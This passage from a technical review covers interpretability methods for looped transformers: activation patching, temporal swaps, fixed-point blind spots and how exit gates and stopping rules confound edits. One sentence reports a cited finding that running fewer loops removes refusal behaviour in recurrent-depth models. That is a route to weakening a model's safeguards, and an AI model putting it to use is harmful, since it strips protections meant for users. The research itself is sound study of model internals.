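Kohli and colleagues also used patching to show that models trained on chains of up to 40 relations only appeared to solve chains of 80. They took a chain of 60 relations and replaced the hidden state at each token position, layer and pass, one at a time, with the corresponding state from a random chain of the same length. Only replacements near the end of the chain had large effects, so the model was inferring the destination from the last few relations and ignoring the rest.

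Patching the early relations had no effect, and this result is convincing because the team also patched the embeddings before the first pass, when nothing had used the original token yet and the patch couldn't be too late. The detailed map covers only one example, but it led the team to change the dataset. In the new version, no relation maps two entities to the same one, so the starting point always matters. The eight-pass model then handled chains of up to 24 relations.

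### Locating a failure by restoring an earlier state

Temporal swaps can also show where a correct answer goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues' main training condition scored only the final answer. The simulated-machine models trained this way answered every test input correctly after pass 32, but after pass 33, six of them together gave 771 wrong answers out of 3,072.

To locate the cause, the researchers took the state after pass 32, reset one or two positions to their own vectors from an earlier pass, and ran pass 33 as usual.

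| Positions reset to their pass-31 vectors | Failures repaired, of 771 | Correct answers broken | Accuracy on all inputs after pass 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 74.9% |
| Symbol 31 | 585 | 137 | 89.5% |
| Symbol 32 | 143 | 1,362 | 35.2% |
| Symbols 31 and 32 | 771 | 0 | 100% |

A sham patch repaired none of the failures, and resetting the neighbouring symbol 30 repaired 53. In three larger models, resetting both positions also repaired all 79 failures, while resetting each position alone repaired 41 and 59.

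Resetting every position to pass 31 would have guaranteed success, because pass 33 would then repeat pass 32. Resetting only the last two positions leaves the other 30 symbols and the table at pass 32. The repair worked every time, so those other positions did not need resetting. The failure at pass 33 must come from what changed at the last two positions during pass 32.

Resetting one symbol at a time doesn't identify either one as the sole cause of the failures. Symbol 31 mattered more in the smaller models, but symbol 32 mattered more in two of the three larger ones. In the smaller models, resetting symbol 32 alone also broke far more answers than it repaired, so the activations at the two positions apparently have to come from matching passes. Counting only the repaired failures would have hidden the newly broken answers.

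These results don't show that the repair lasts. The double reset makes the last two positions repeat pass 32, which had given the right answer the first time. After one more pass without another edit, accuracy in the smaller models fell to 63.7 per cent, slightly below the 65.5 per cent of the unedited models at that point.

The larger models' results fit a one-pass delay in the failure just as well as a lasting repair. Their accuracy after pass 34 was 93.4 per cent with the reset and 76.8 per cent without it, but a one-pass delay should also have given about 94.9 per cent, the unedited models' accuracy after pass 33. Only a longer run could tell the two apart.

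Training solved the problem more thoroughly. In models trained to answer correctly at all 32 symbols after the last pass, no correct final answer became wrong at pass 33.

### A patch can arrive too late

The models trained on all 32 symbols keep their answers, which makes them useful for testing late patches. Zhou and colleagues copied the vector at symbol 16 from a different input, the donor, and checked whether the answer at symbol 17 followed the donor. It did in 95 per cent of pairs when they inserted the vector after pass 16, and in none when they inserted it after pass 20.

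A further test suggests that the patch after pass 20 failed because symbol 17 had already used symbol 16's original value, and a new value no longer affected it. The researchers inserted the vector after pass 20 again, but also reset symbol 17 to its own vector from pass 16, before the model had computed symbol 17's answer. The result returned to 95 per cent, compared with 26 per cent when they reset symbol 17 alone. The failed patch therefore does not show that symbol 16 no longer matters by pass 20, or that the vector lacks the necessary information.

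The result also depends on which pass the donor vector comes from. When the team took it from pass 20 of the donor run instead of pass 16, the combined edit gave 26 per cent, no better than the reset alone. Yet the output head could still decode the right machine state and output from the pass-20 vector in every case, much as it could still identify the entities that Liang and colleagues' model could no longer use.

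Freezing a position extends the temporal swap by writing the same earlier vector back after every later pass. Zhou and colleagues froze each symbol's vector on the pass where its answer first appeared. This cut accuracy at pass 32 from 100 to 4 per cent in models that normally kept 99.8 per cent of their final answers through pass 64. Freezing the vectors two passes later left accuracy at 99.8 per cent.

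As a control, they stored each prediction outside the model and left the state alone, and every answer stayed correct. The answers were therefore right when the freeze began, but later symbols still needed the updates that the freeze prevented. A maze-solving network that another team trained and released gave a similar result. It solved none of 32 mazes when the researchers froze each pixel as soon as its answer arrived, and all 32 when they waited four more passes before freezing it.

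### Why a settled state makes every patch look harmless

Zhang and colleagues describe a blind spot in many tests on looped models. Suppose the encoded input stays constant and the state reaches a fixed point $h^*$ by pass $\tau$. They state as a proposition that skipping $k$ passes after that point can't change the output if the state settles at least $k$ passes before the end. The Jacobians of the later passes are also identical, as are any features that a researcher extracts from them.

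Since $F(h^*) = h^*$, any number of further passes gives $h^*$ again. Patching between two settled passes changes nothing, because it replaces a vector with an identical copy. This argument does not apply to the passes before $\tau$, where the model may have done all its computation.

Suppose a model follows five links in a graph, one per pass, and then stays at the destination until pass 20. If an experimenter skips pass 3, the next pass follows the third link instead. Any single pass therefore looks dispensable, even though the model needs five passes to reach the destination. The answer would change only if the experimenter skipped at least 16 passes.

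Real states rarely stop completely, so the approximate version matters more in practice. If every remaining step has length at most $\varepsilon$, adding up the skipped steps gives

$$\lVert h_T - h_{T-k} \rVert \le k\varepsilon.$$

A temporal swap that copies part of the state from pass $s$ into a later pass $t$ initially changes the state by at most $(t-s)\varepsilon$. If each later pass multiplies distances by at most $L$, the final state changes by at most $L^{T-t}(t-s)\varepsilon$.

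If a state has length 100 and each pass moves it by at most 0.1, patching the state from pass 20 into pass 24 changes it by at most 0.4, or 0.4 per cent of its length. With $L = 0.8$ and eight passes left, that difference shrinks to at most 0.07 by the end. The patch would have almost no effect, even at a position that holds the answer.

Zhang and colleagues saw the problem in 64 small models trained on two simple bit-string tasks. All were perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Fifty solved enough longer inputs to test the effect of skipping one pass. All 50 still solved every example they had solved without the skip, so the test could not distinguish models that generalised well from those that did not.

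They suggest repeating the skip test from every starting pass, and report that skips were harmless only once the computation had finished. But under their formal definition, a skip gives $h_{T-k}$ wherever it starts, so the starting pass should matter only if the input changes during the run. The test they ran may have differed from the definition.

Patching while the computation is still running avoids the blind spot. In their models that compute a running result, Zhang and colleagues replaced the state at one position on one pass with a state from elsewhere, then let the loop finish. The damage spread to later positions that the model had not yet solved, but not to those it had already solved. The boundary between affected and unaffected positions moved forward at the same rate as the model solved new ones.

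But even these patches can misleadingly show almost no effect. Replacing the stored value at a solved position caused 95 to 99 per cent damage there in three kinds of model, but only 2 per cent in a fourth, because that kind restores the right value within a pass. The fourth kind also undid transplants from other inputs.

Before interpreting a null result, an experimenter should measure how far apart the donor and recipient activations were and whether the difference persisted through the next pass. The first check matters most for late temporal swaps in re-read loops, where nearly all tokens settle, and less in the smaller Ouro, where most tokens do not. In cross-example swaps, the donor and recipient activations usually differ even after settling, because different inputs normally have different fixed points, but later passes may still undo the edit.

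### Models with two recurrent states

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) solves puzzles such as sudoku and mazes with 27 million parameters. It has a fast state $z_L$, which it updates several times for each update of a slow state $z_H$:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\, z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\, z_L).$$

The puzzle $x$ enters every fast update, so this is a re-read loop. The model computes its answer from $z_H$. Because the model has two states, we can patch one without patching the other.

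Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, patched between sixteen steps, each containing several updates. On sudoku, copying $z_H$ from a later step to an earlier one slightly improved accuracy, and copying in the other direction reduced it. They take this as evidence that $z_H$ gradually refines a solution. However, freezing $z_L$ had almost no effect, so copying $z_H$ is close to copying the whole state, and the result may show little more than that additional steps help.

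Setting $z_H$ to zero for one step lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points at the first step and 26 at the last. The drop may be larger at the last step because the model has fewer steps left to recover, so it doesn't establish that $z_H$ becomes more important. Patches from other puzzles are better evidence for what $z_H$ contains, because they moved the output towards the donor puzzle and overwrote some of the digits given in the recipient puzzle.

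On mazes, which state appeared more important depended on the kind of edit. Setting $z_L$ to zero at every step reduced the share of valid paths by 8.5 points, compared with 32.5 for $z_H$. But inserting another maze's $z_L$ from the fifth step on reduced it by 43 to 56 points, while inserting another maze's $z_H$ had little effect until the last step. The model can perhaps rebuild a zeroed $z_L$ from $z_H$ and the maze, whereas a $z_L$ from another maze supplies a plausible but wrong route.

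Rodrigues and Kang conclude that $z_L$ carries the unfinished path. However, a drop in valid paths could also come from a mismatch between the two states, so counting how often the output followed the donor's path would give more direct evidence. The large effect of $z_H$ at the last step is expected because the output head reads that state directly.

A settled HRM state can also be wrong. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) reports that the model has several fixed points, some of them false solutions, and that it tends to stay at the first one it reaches. Skipping passes at such a point would leave the answer unchanged, which shows only that the model's state has stopped changing.

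Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, tested how far the effect of a patch travels by adding noise at one cell of a puzzle and measuring how much of the resulting change stayed nearby. The Tiny Recursive Model is a relative of HRM that uses one module for both kinds of update. Within the same cycle, 58 per cent of the change in its slow state stayed within one cell along the maze path. When they followed the change into another cycle, the figure was 3.9 per cent, close to the 2.6 per cent expected if location made no difference.

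An experimenter who looked only at the patched cell a cycle later could therefore miss most of the effect. For mazes and sudoku, Miyanishi and Morimura set the noise so that it weakened the patched cell's own prediction by about 30 per cent. Setting the noise this way is a useful control for null results, since an edit that barely affects its own position can't be expected to affect others.

### Reading the state after a patch

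When researchers judge a patch by decoding the state immediately afterwards, their choice of decoder can determine the result. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined Huginn on 100 short arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) × 2. They decoded the state after each of the four core layers both by applying the output head directly and by running the state through the coda first.

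After the fourth layer, direct decoding produced words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda turned the same state into digits. After the first layer, the coda instead produced words such as "answer" and "clarification", and direct decoding produced mostly digits. A patch that replaced one number with another might therefore seem to have done nothing if read with the wrong decoder.

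Lu and colleagues also looked for signs that Huginn works out the intermediate result before the final one, and found few. They note that their decoders may have missed them and propose activation patching as a next step.

A suitable decoder can still miss damage that causes errors on later passes. In models that compute one row of the pattern per pass, Kavuncu and Hafez rotated each token's state by about 34 degrees on one pass. Immediately afterwards, the state still decoded to exactly the right row in at least 96.9 per cent of cases in every model, but a later pass went wrong in 56 to 100 per cent of those cases, depending on the model.

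The opposite error is to assume that the model uses whatever a decoder can find. Rodrigues and Kang decoded properties such as rule violations from HRM's state with about 90 per cent accuracy, but removing the directions they used for decoding did no more harm than removing random ones.

Researchers should judge a patch by both the model's final answer and what the model's state appears to contain. The final answer alone can't distinguish a patch that had no effect from one that had an effect which later passes undid. Decoding after every pass, with a decoder that works at the layer being read, can help distinguish them.

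## Does an edit change how long the model runs?

An edit can change the number of passes only if the model's stopping rule depends on something the edit alters. Noise shifts the exit gates of Ouro and LoopUS in different directions. There is very little evidence yet about steering. Any such shift makes an experiment harder to interpret, because a different number of passes can change the answer by itself.

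The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of passes (the depth), which no edit can change. Wang and Reid used fixed depths throughout, so changes in depth can't explain their results.

### Rules that wait for the loop to settle

Huginn has an optional rule that stops processing a token once successive predictions nearly agree. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) reports that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between those predictions, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, must fall below 0.0005. Other stopping rules measure how far the state itself moves.

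Take a one-number loop that stops once a pass moves the state by less than 0.01. If the state has already settled, the loop stops after one pass. Now add a disturbance of size 1, which each pass multiplies by $J$. Pass $n$ moves the state by

$$J^{\,n-1}(1-J).$$

At $J = 0.5$, this first falls below 0.01 on pass 7, and at $J = 0.9$, on pass 23. An edit can therefore make the model run much longer without changing its final answer.

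The rule can also stop too early, because a small step can mean either that the disturbance has nearly gone or that it is fading slowly. The remaining disturbance is $J/(1-J)$ times the last step, which is a factor of nine at $J = 0.9$. After 23 passes, about 9 per cent of the edit is still there.

The KL test has the same weakness. For small changes, the divergence is about half the variance of the change in the output scores, so a threshold of 0.0005 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.03. If the disturbance to the scores starts at 1, the test stops the loop after 5 passes at $J = 0.5$ and after 12 at $J = 0.9$, with 28 per cent of the disturbance remaining in the second case.

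Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025), in *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, propose deciding when to stop by how much the step size changes from one pass to the next. They report that this works better than the KL test and takes less time. But step size also changes little when steps shrink slowly, so this rule can stop a loop early. With a threshold of 0.01, it would stop the $J = 0.9$ loop after three passes, with 73 per cent of the disturbance left, though in practice one would choose a different threshold.

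With a sustained edit, whether the loop stops early can depend on which states the stopping rule compares. Suppose an experimenter adds $v$ before every pass and the loop settles at a displaced state $h'$, so that each pass turns $h' + v$ back into $h'$. If the rule compares successive outputs, the difference is zero and the loop stops. If it compares each output with the edited input, the difference always has length $\lVert v \rVert$, and the loop runs for its maximum number of passes.

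### Exit gates and routers

Trained stopping rules go back to adaptive computation time, which Alex Graves proposed in 2016. A small unit outputs a halting probability at each step, and the network stops when the running total gets close to 1. A penalty during training discourages long runs. In PonderNet (2021), the output is instead the probability of stopping at the current step, given that the model is still running.

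Ouro's gate follows PonderNet. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, define it as

$$\lambda_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b), \qquad p_t = \lambda_t \prod_{j<t} (1-\lambda_j),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $p_t$ is the probability of stopping exactly at pass $t$. The last pass gets whatever probability is left. The model stops at the first pass where $p_1 + \dots + p_t$ reaches a chosen threshold.

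Adding $\alpha d$ to the state just before the gate changes the gate's input by $\alpha\, w \cdot d$. An edit perpendicular to $w$ therefore doesn't affect stopping immediately, but it can do so later, because the next pass may turn part of the edit towards $w$.

Take a four-pass model like Ouro with exit probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49. The mean depth is

$$1(0.03) + 2(0.14) + 3(0.34) + 4(0.49) = 3.29.$$

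The model reaches pass 3 with probability 0.83, and if it does, it stops there with probability 0.34/0.83, or 0.41. If an edit reduces the gate's input by about 1, that 0.41 falls to 0.20. The last two exit probabilities then become 0.17 and 0.66, and the mean depth rises to about 3.46.

The number of passes the model runs depends on the threshold. The edit lowers the running total after pass 3 from 0.51 to 0.34. With a threshold of 0.5, the model then stops at pass 4 instead of pass 3. With or without the edit, it stops at pass 3 if the threshold is 0.3 and runs all four passes if it is 0.9. A change of 0.17 in mean depth can therefore mean one extra pass or none.

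Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found a large gap of this kind in models they trained themselves. One model's gate predicted an average of 3.7 passes out of eight, but with a 90 per cent threshold the model ran 7.8 passes per token. Another model, with a different training loss and a lower threshold, ran 2.8 passes per token, but a batch of 32 sequences took 4.4 because a batch runs until its slowest token stops. An edit to one token can therefore make the whole batch run longer.

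Ouro's released code always computes every pass, as Pagadala found, and the gate only selects which pass's state goes to the output head for each token. An edit that shifts the gate therefore changes the prediction but not the amount of computation. If the gate selects a token's state from pass 3, an edit to that token on pass 4 can't affect its own prediction, though later tokens can still attend to its edited keys and values.

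If the model actually skips the remaining passes, a scheduled edit may never happen. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) found in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs* that with a threshold of 0.3, nearly all prompt tokens and about 80 per cent of generated tokens in the Thinking versions of Ouro exit at pass 2. An edit planned for pass 3 would miss those tokens.

Mixture-of-Recursions (2025) uses a router to set the number of passes for each token. Any edit can change a token's content, but only an edit made before the router's last decision can also change how many passes the token gets. Wu and colleagues describe the routing budget as fixed in training. If only a fixed number of tokens can get another pass, an edit that gives one to "Italy" may take one away from "capital".

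### What do trained gates respond to?

If a gate responds to a problem's difficulty, an edit that makes the problem harder should lengthen the run. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, found such gates in small models trained on modular arithmetic. The gates assigned more exit probability to later passes when the expressions were longer.

Those gates still worked worse than a simple rule that stops when the best answer's score is far enough ahead of the runner-up's. With that rule, a model trained with fixed loss weights for each pass needed 1.4 passes on average to reach 95 per cent accuracy. A model trained together with a linear gate needed 2.8.

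Popescu and colleagues traced the problem to the gate's probabilities, which also weight each pass's training loss, so the gate shapes the states it later uses. When they froze the models and trained new gates, the new gates stopped the fixed-weight model efficiently but didn't improve the jointly trained one.

Ouro's gate shows little sign of tracking difficulty. Olszowiec and colleagues tested the smaller model on mathematics problems at five difficulty levels, and the pass on which its gate output peaked was only 0.08 passes later at the hardest level than at the easiest. Mishra and colleagues found that most tokens exit on the same pass as the token before them. They attribute this to a training term that pushes each token's exit probabilities to spread across the passes, and suggest applying the term to the exit probabilities averaged over a batch instead.

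Simple rules do about as well as Ouro's gate. Popescu and colleagues compared the gate with the best simple rule on six benchmarks for each of two model sizes. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer passes in seven, including three in which it was also more accurate.

If Ouro's gate depends mostly on the pass number, editing the content should barely affect it. Consistent with this, *Steering a Loop* (Suiche, 2026) reports that a steering vector changed the larger Ouro's exit depth by only 0.015 passes, against a mean of 3.39. However, the gate was inactive, and Suiche measured its output only on the prompt.

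The gate's training also makes its output hard to interpret. In a second training stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and taught the gate whether the latest pass had helped. If that pass reduced the prediction loss by $I$, the target probability of continuing was

$$\sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big),$$

with $I$ set to zero if the loss had not fallen. At $I = 0$ this is 0.44, so the target for exiting never exceeds 0.56. A gate that matched its targets would stay near 0.5 once further passes stopped helping, and a tiny edit could push it across 0.5 in either direction.

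### Gate measurements with and without noise

Olszowiec and colleagues measured the delay between the answer becoming fixed and the gates firing. They counted a token as fixed once its most likely word stopped changing from pass to pass, and a gate as firing once its exit probability stayed above 0.5. The table gives averages for runs without noise.

| Model | Passes run | Word fixed at pass | Gate fires at pass | Gap |
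|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 6 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 6 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 6 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 2.1 | 18.7 | 16.6 |

These gaps probably overstate how late Ouro would stop in practice. All four averages exceed the four passes used in its training, and its own stopping rule adds up the exit probabilities. In the worked example, the running total passed 0.5 on pass 3, although the gate's output had never exceeded 0.41. LoopUS normally uses a threshold of 0.9 instead of 0.5, so its figure doesn't describe its normal stopping point either.

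Passes that run after a word is fixed may still be useful. When Mishra and colleagues limited the smaller Ouro to two passes, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 76.6 to 58.8 per cent. Olszowiec and colleagues let every token run all its passes, so later tokens could always attend to fully processed earlier ones. A few wrong words can also spoil a long calculation, even if most are right.

The same team then added noise before the first pass and tracked the gates. On one set of harmful requests, the noise made Ouro-2.6B's gate less likely to stop the model. The share of tokens with an exit probability above 0.5 fell by 22 to 44 percentage points from the third pass on. In LoopUS that share rose by 25 to 54 points, making its gate more likely to stop the model.

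The pattern doesn't hold for the whole Ouro family. On the fourth pass, the share in the smaller model rose from 44–47 per cent with little or no noise to 55–72 per cent with noise at twice the norm or more.

Even the large shift in Ouro-2.6B might hardly change how many passes it runs. Its mean exit probability from the fourth pass on stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 at every noise level, so the exit probabilities of many tokens may have crossed 0.5 by only a small margin. If an edit lowered the gate's output from 0.51 to 0.49 on each of three successive passes, the share of passes above 0.5 would drop from 100 per cent to zero, but the running total would fall only from 0.88 to 0.87.

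Strong noise also changed the text, so the gates were partly responding to different words. The results at twice the norm are more informative because most of Ouro-2.6B's answers were still fluent and on topic, though their wording differed considerably from the clean ones. With this noise, the share above 0.5 on the third pass was 15 per cent, compared with 53 to 61 per cent from the third pass on in clean runs. The experiment did not stop any runs early, so it did not measure the effect on actual depth.

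Whether a disturbance lengthens or shortens a run can depend on the stopping rule. With disturbances of at least four times the norm, Ouro-2.6B's confidence in its top word rose, while its gate became less likely to stop it. A rule that stops the model when confidence is high would have tended to end those runs sooner. In LoopUS, with a disturbance of eight times the norm, confidence fell from pass to pass while the gate became more likely to stop the model.

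### Separating content from depth

When an edit changes both the answer and the pass at which the model stops, interpreting it requires knowing how much the change in depth alone could have affected the answer. Mishra and colleagues measured the smaller Ouro model's accuracy at fixed depths, without any edit.

| Benchmark | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 58.8% | 74.2% | 76.6% |
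| MATH500 | 36.4% | 61.9% | 64.2% |
| MMLU | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% |

An edit that only stopped every token after two passes instead of three would lower the score by 15 points on GSM8K and 25 on MATH500. One that only added a fourth pass would raise both scores by about two points, so shortening a run is the more serious confound. Depth can affect other behaviour too. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* that running fewer passes, with no edit at all, made models less safe.

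An edit that makes the model stop early can also look more durable than it is, because the later passes that might have undone it never run. Later passes undid many of Wang and Reid's swaps on Ouro's second pass, for example, but those swaps would have appeared to last if they had also made the model stop there.

The remedy is to compare runs at fixed depth with runs that stop freely. Let $y(a, T)$ be the rate at which the model gives the new answer after $T$ passes, with $a = 1$ for edited runs and $a = 0$ for unedited ones. If unedited runs stop at $T_0$ and edited runs at $T_1$, the difference between freely stopping runs is

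$$y(1,T_1) - y(0,T_0) = \underbrace{y(1,T_0) - y(0,T_0)}_{\text{edit at fixed depth}} + \underbrace{y(1,T_1) - y(1,T_0)}_{\text{change of depth}}.$$

Suppose unedited runs stop after four passes and give the new answer 2 per cent of the time at any depth. Edited runs stop after three passes and give it 30 per cent of the time, but would give it only 20 per cent of the time after four. When each run stops on its own, the edited runs' rate is 28 points higher. If depth is fixed at four passes, the edit accounts for 18 of those points, and the other 10 come from stopping a pass earlier. If depth is fixed at three, the edit accounts for all 28. Because the split depends on the depth chosen, experimenters should report results with and without the edit at both depths.

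When each token stops separately, a control needs to match the depth of every token, not just the average. It can do this by recording each token's stopping pass in the unedited run and imposing it on the edited run. Both runs have to process the same text, because one changed word alters the gate's input at every later token. In a second comparison, both runs can generate their own text and stop freely.

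For questions with a single stopping decision, an experimenter can test many stopping rules on one full run. Pagadala ran every question for all four passes, stored the results, and calculated afterwards where each rule would have stopped. On 600 questions, stopping the model early gave the same exits and predictions as the calculation. Recording edited and unedited runs in this way would show how the edit changes the number of passes at many thresholds. Several thresholds are worth testing because Pagadala compared two stopping methods, and the one that saved more passes changed when the thresholds were selected differently.

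That shortcut doesn't carry over to generated text if tokens really stop early, because a stopped token produces no keys and values on the passes it skips. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, leaving those entries empty made predictions worse than those of a model without a gate at the same depth, while reusing the token's last entries made them better. An edit that only makes "Italy" stop sooner could therefore affect every later word, and how much depends on how the code handles the missing entries.

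An edit may also make the model stop on the wrong pass even though another pass still gives the right answer. Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, distinguish stopping errors from failures to reach the answer by measuring accuracy twice, once at the pass the stopping rule selects and once counting an input as solved if any pass gives the right answer. If an edit lowers only the first figure, it has probably disrupted the stopping. The second figure overstates ordinary accuracy because it uses the correct answer to pick the pass, and a model whose prediction keeps changing gets more chances to be right.

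If the model has an exit gate, an experimenter can also prevent the edit from affecting when the model stops. The loop continues from the edited state, but the experimenter replaces the gate's output with its value from the unedited run. In the reverse test, the experimenter changes only the gate's output.

Even when the number of passes per token is fixed, an edit can change the total computation by changing how many tokens the model writes. *The Halt Vector* (2026) describes a steering direction with this effect in a model that reasons in written text. Steering one way ended the reasoning almost at once, and steering the other way stopped it from ending at all. The correlation between steering strength and length was −0.60, compared with +0.09 for a control vector of the same size. In a looped model, an edit like this could double the total number of passes without changing the number per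 token, so passes per token and tokens per answer need separate measurements.
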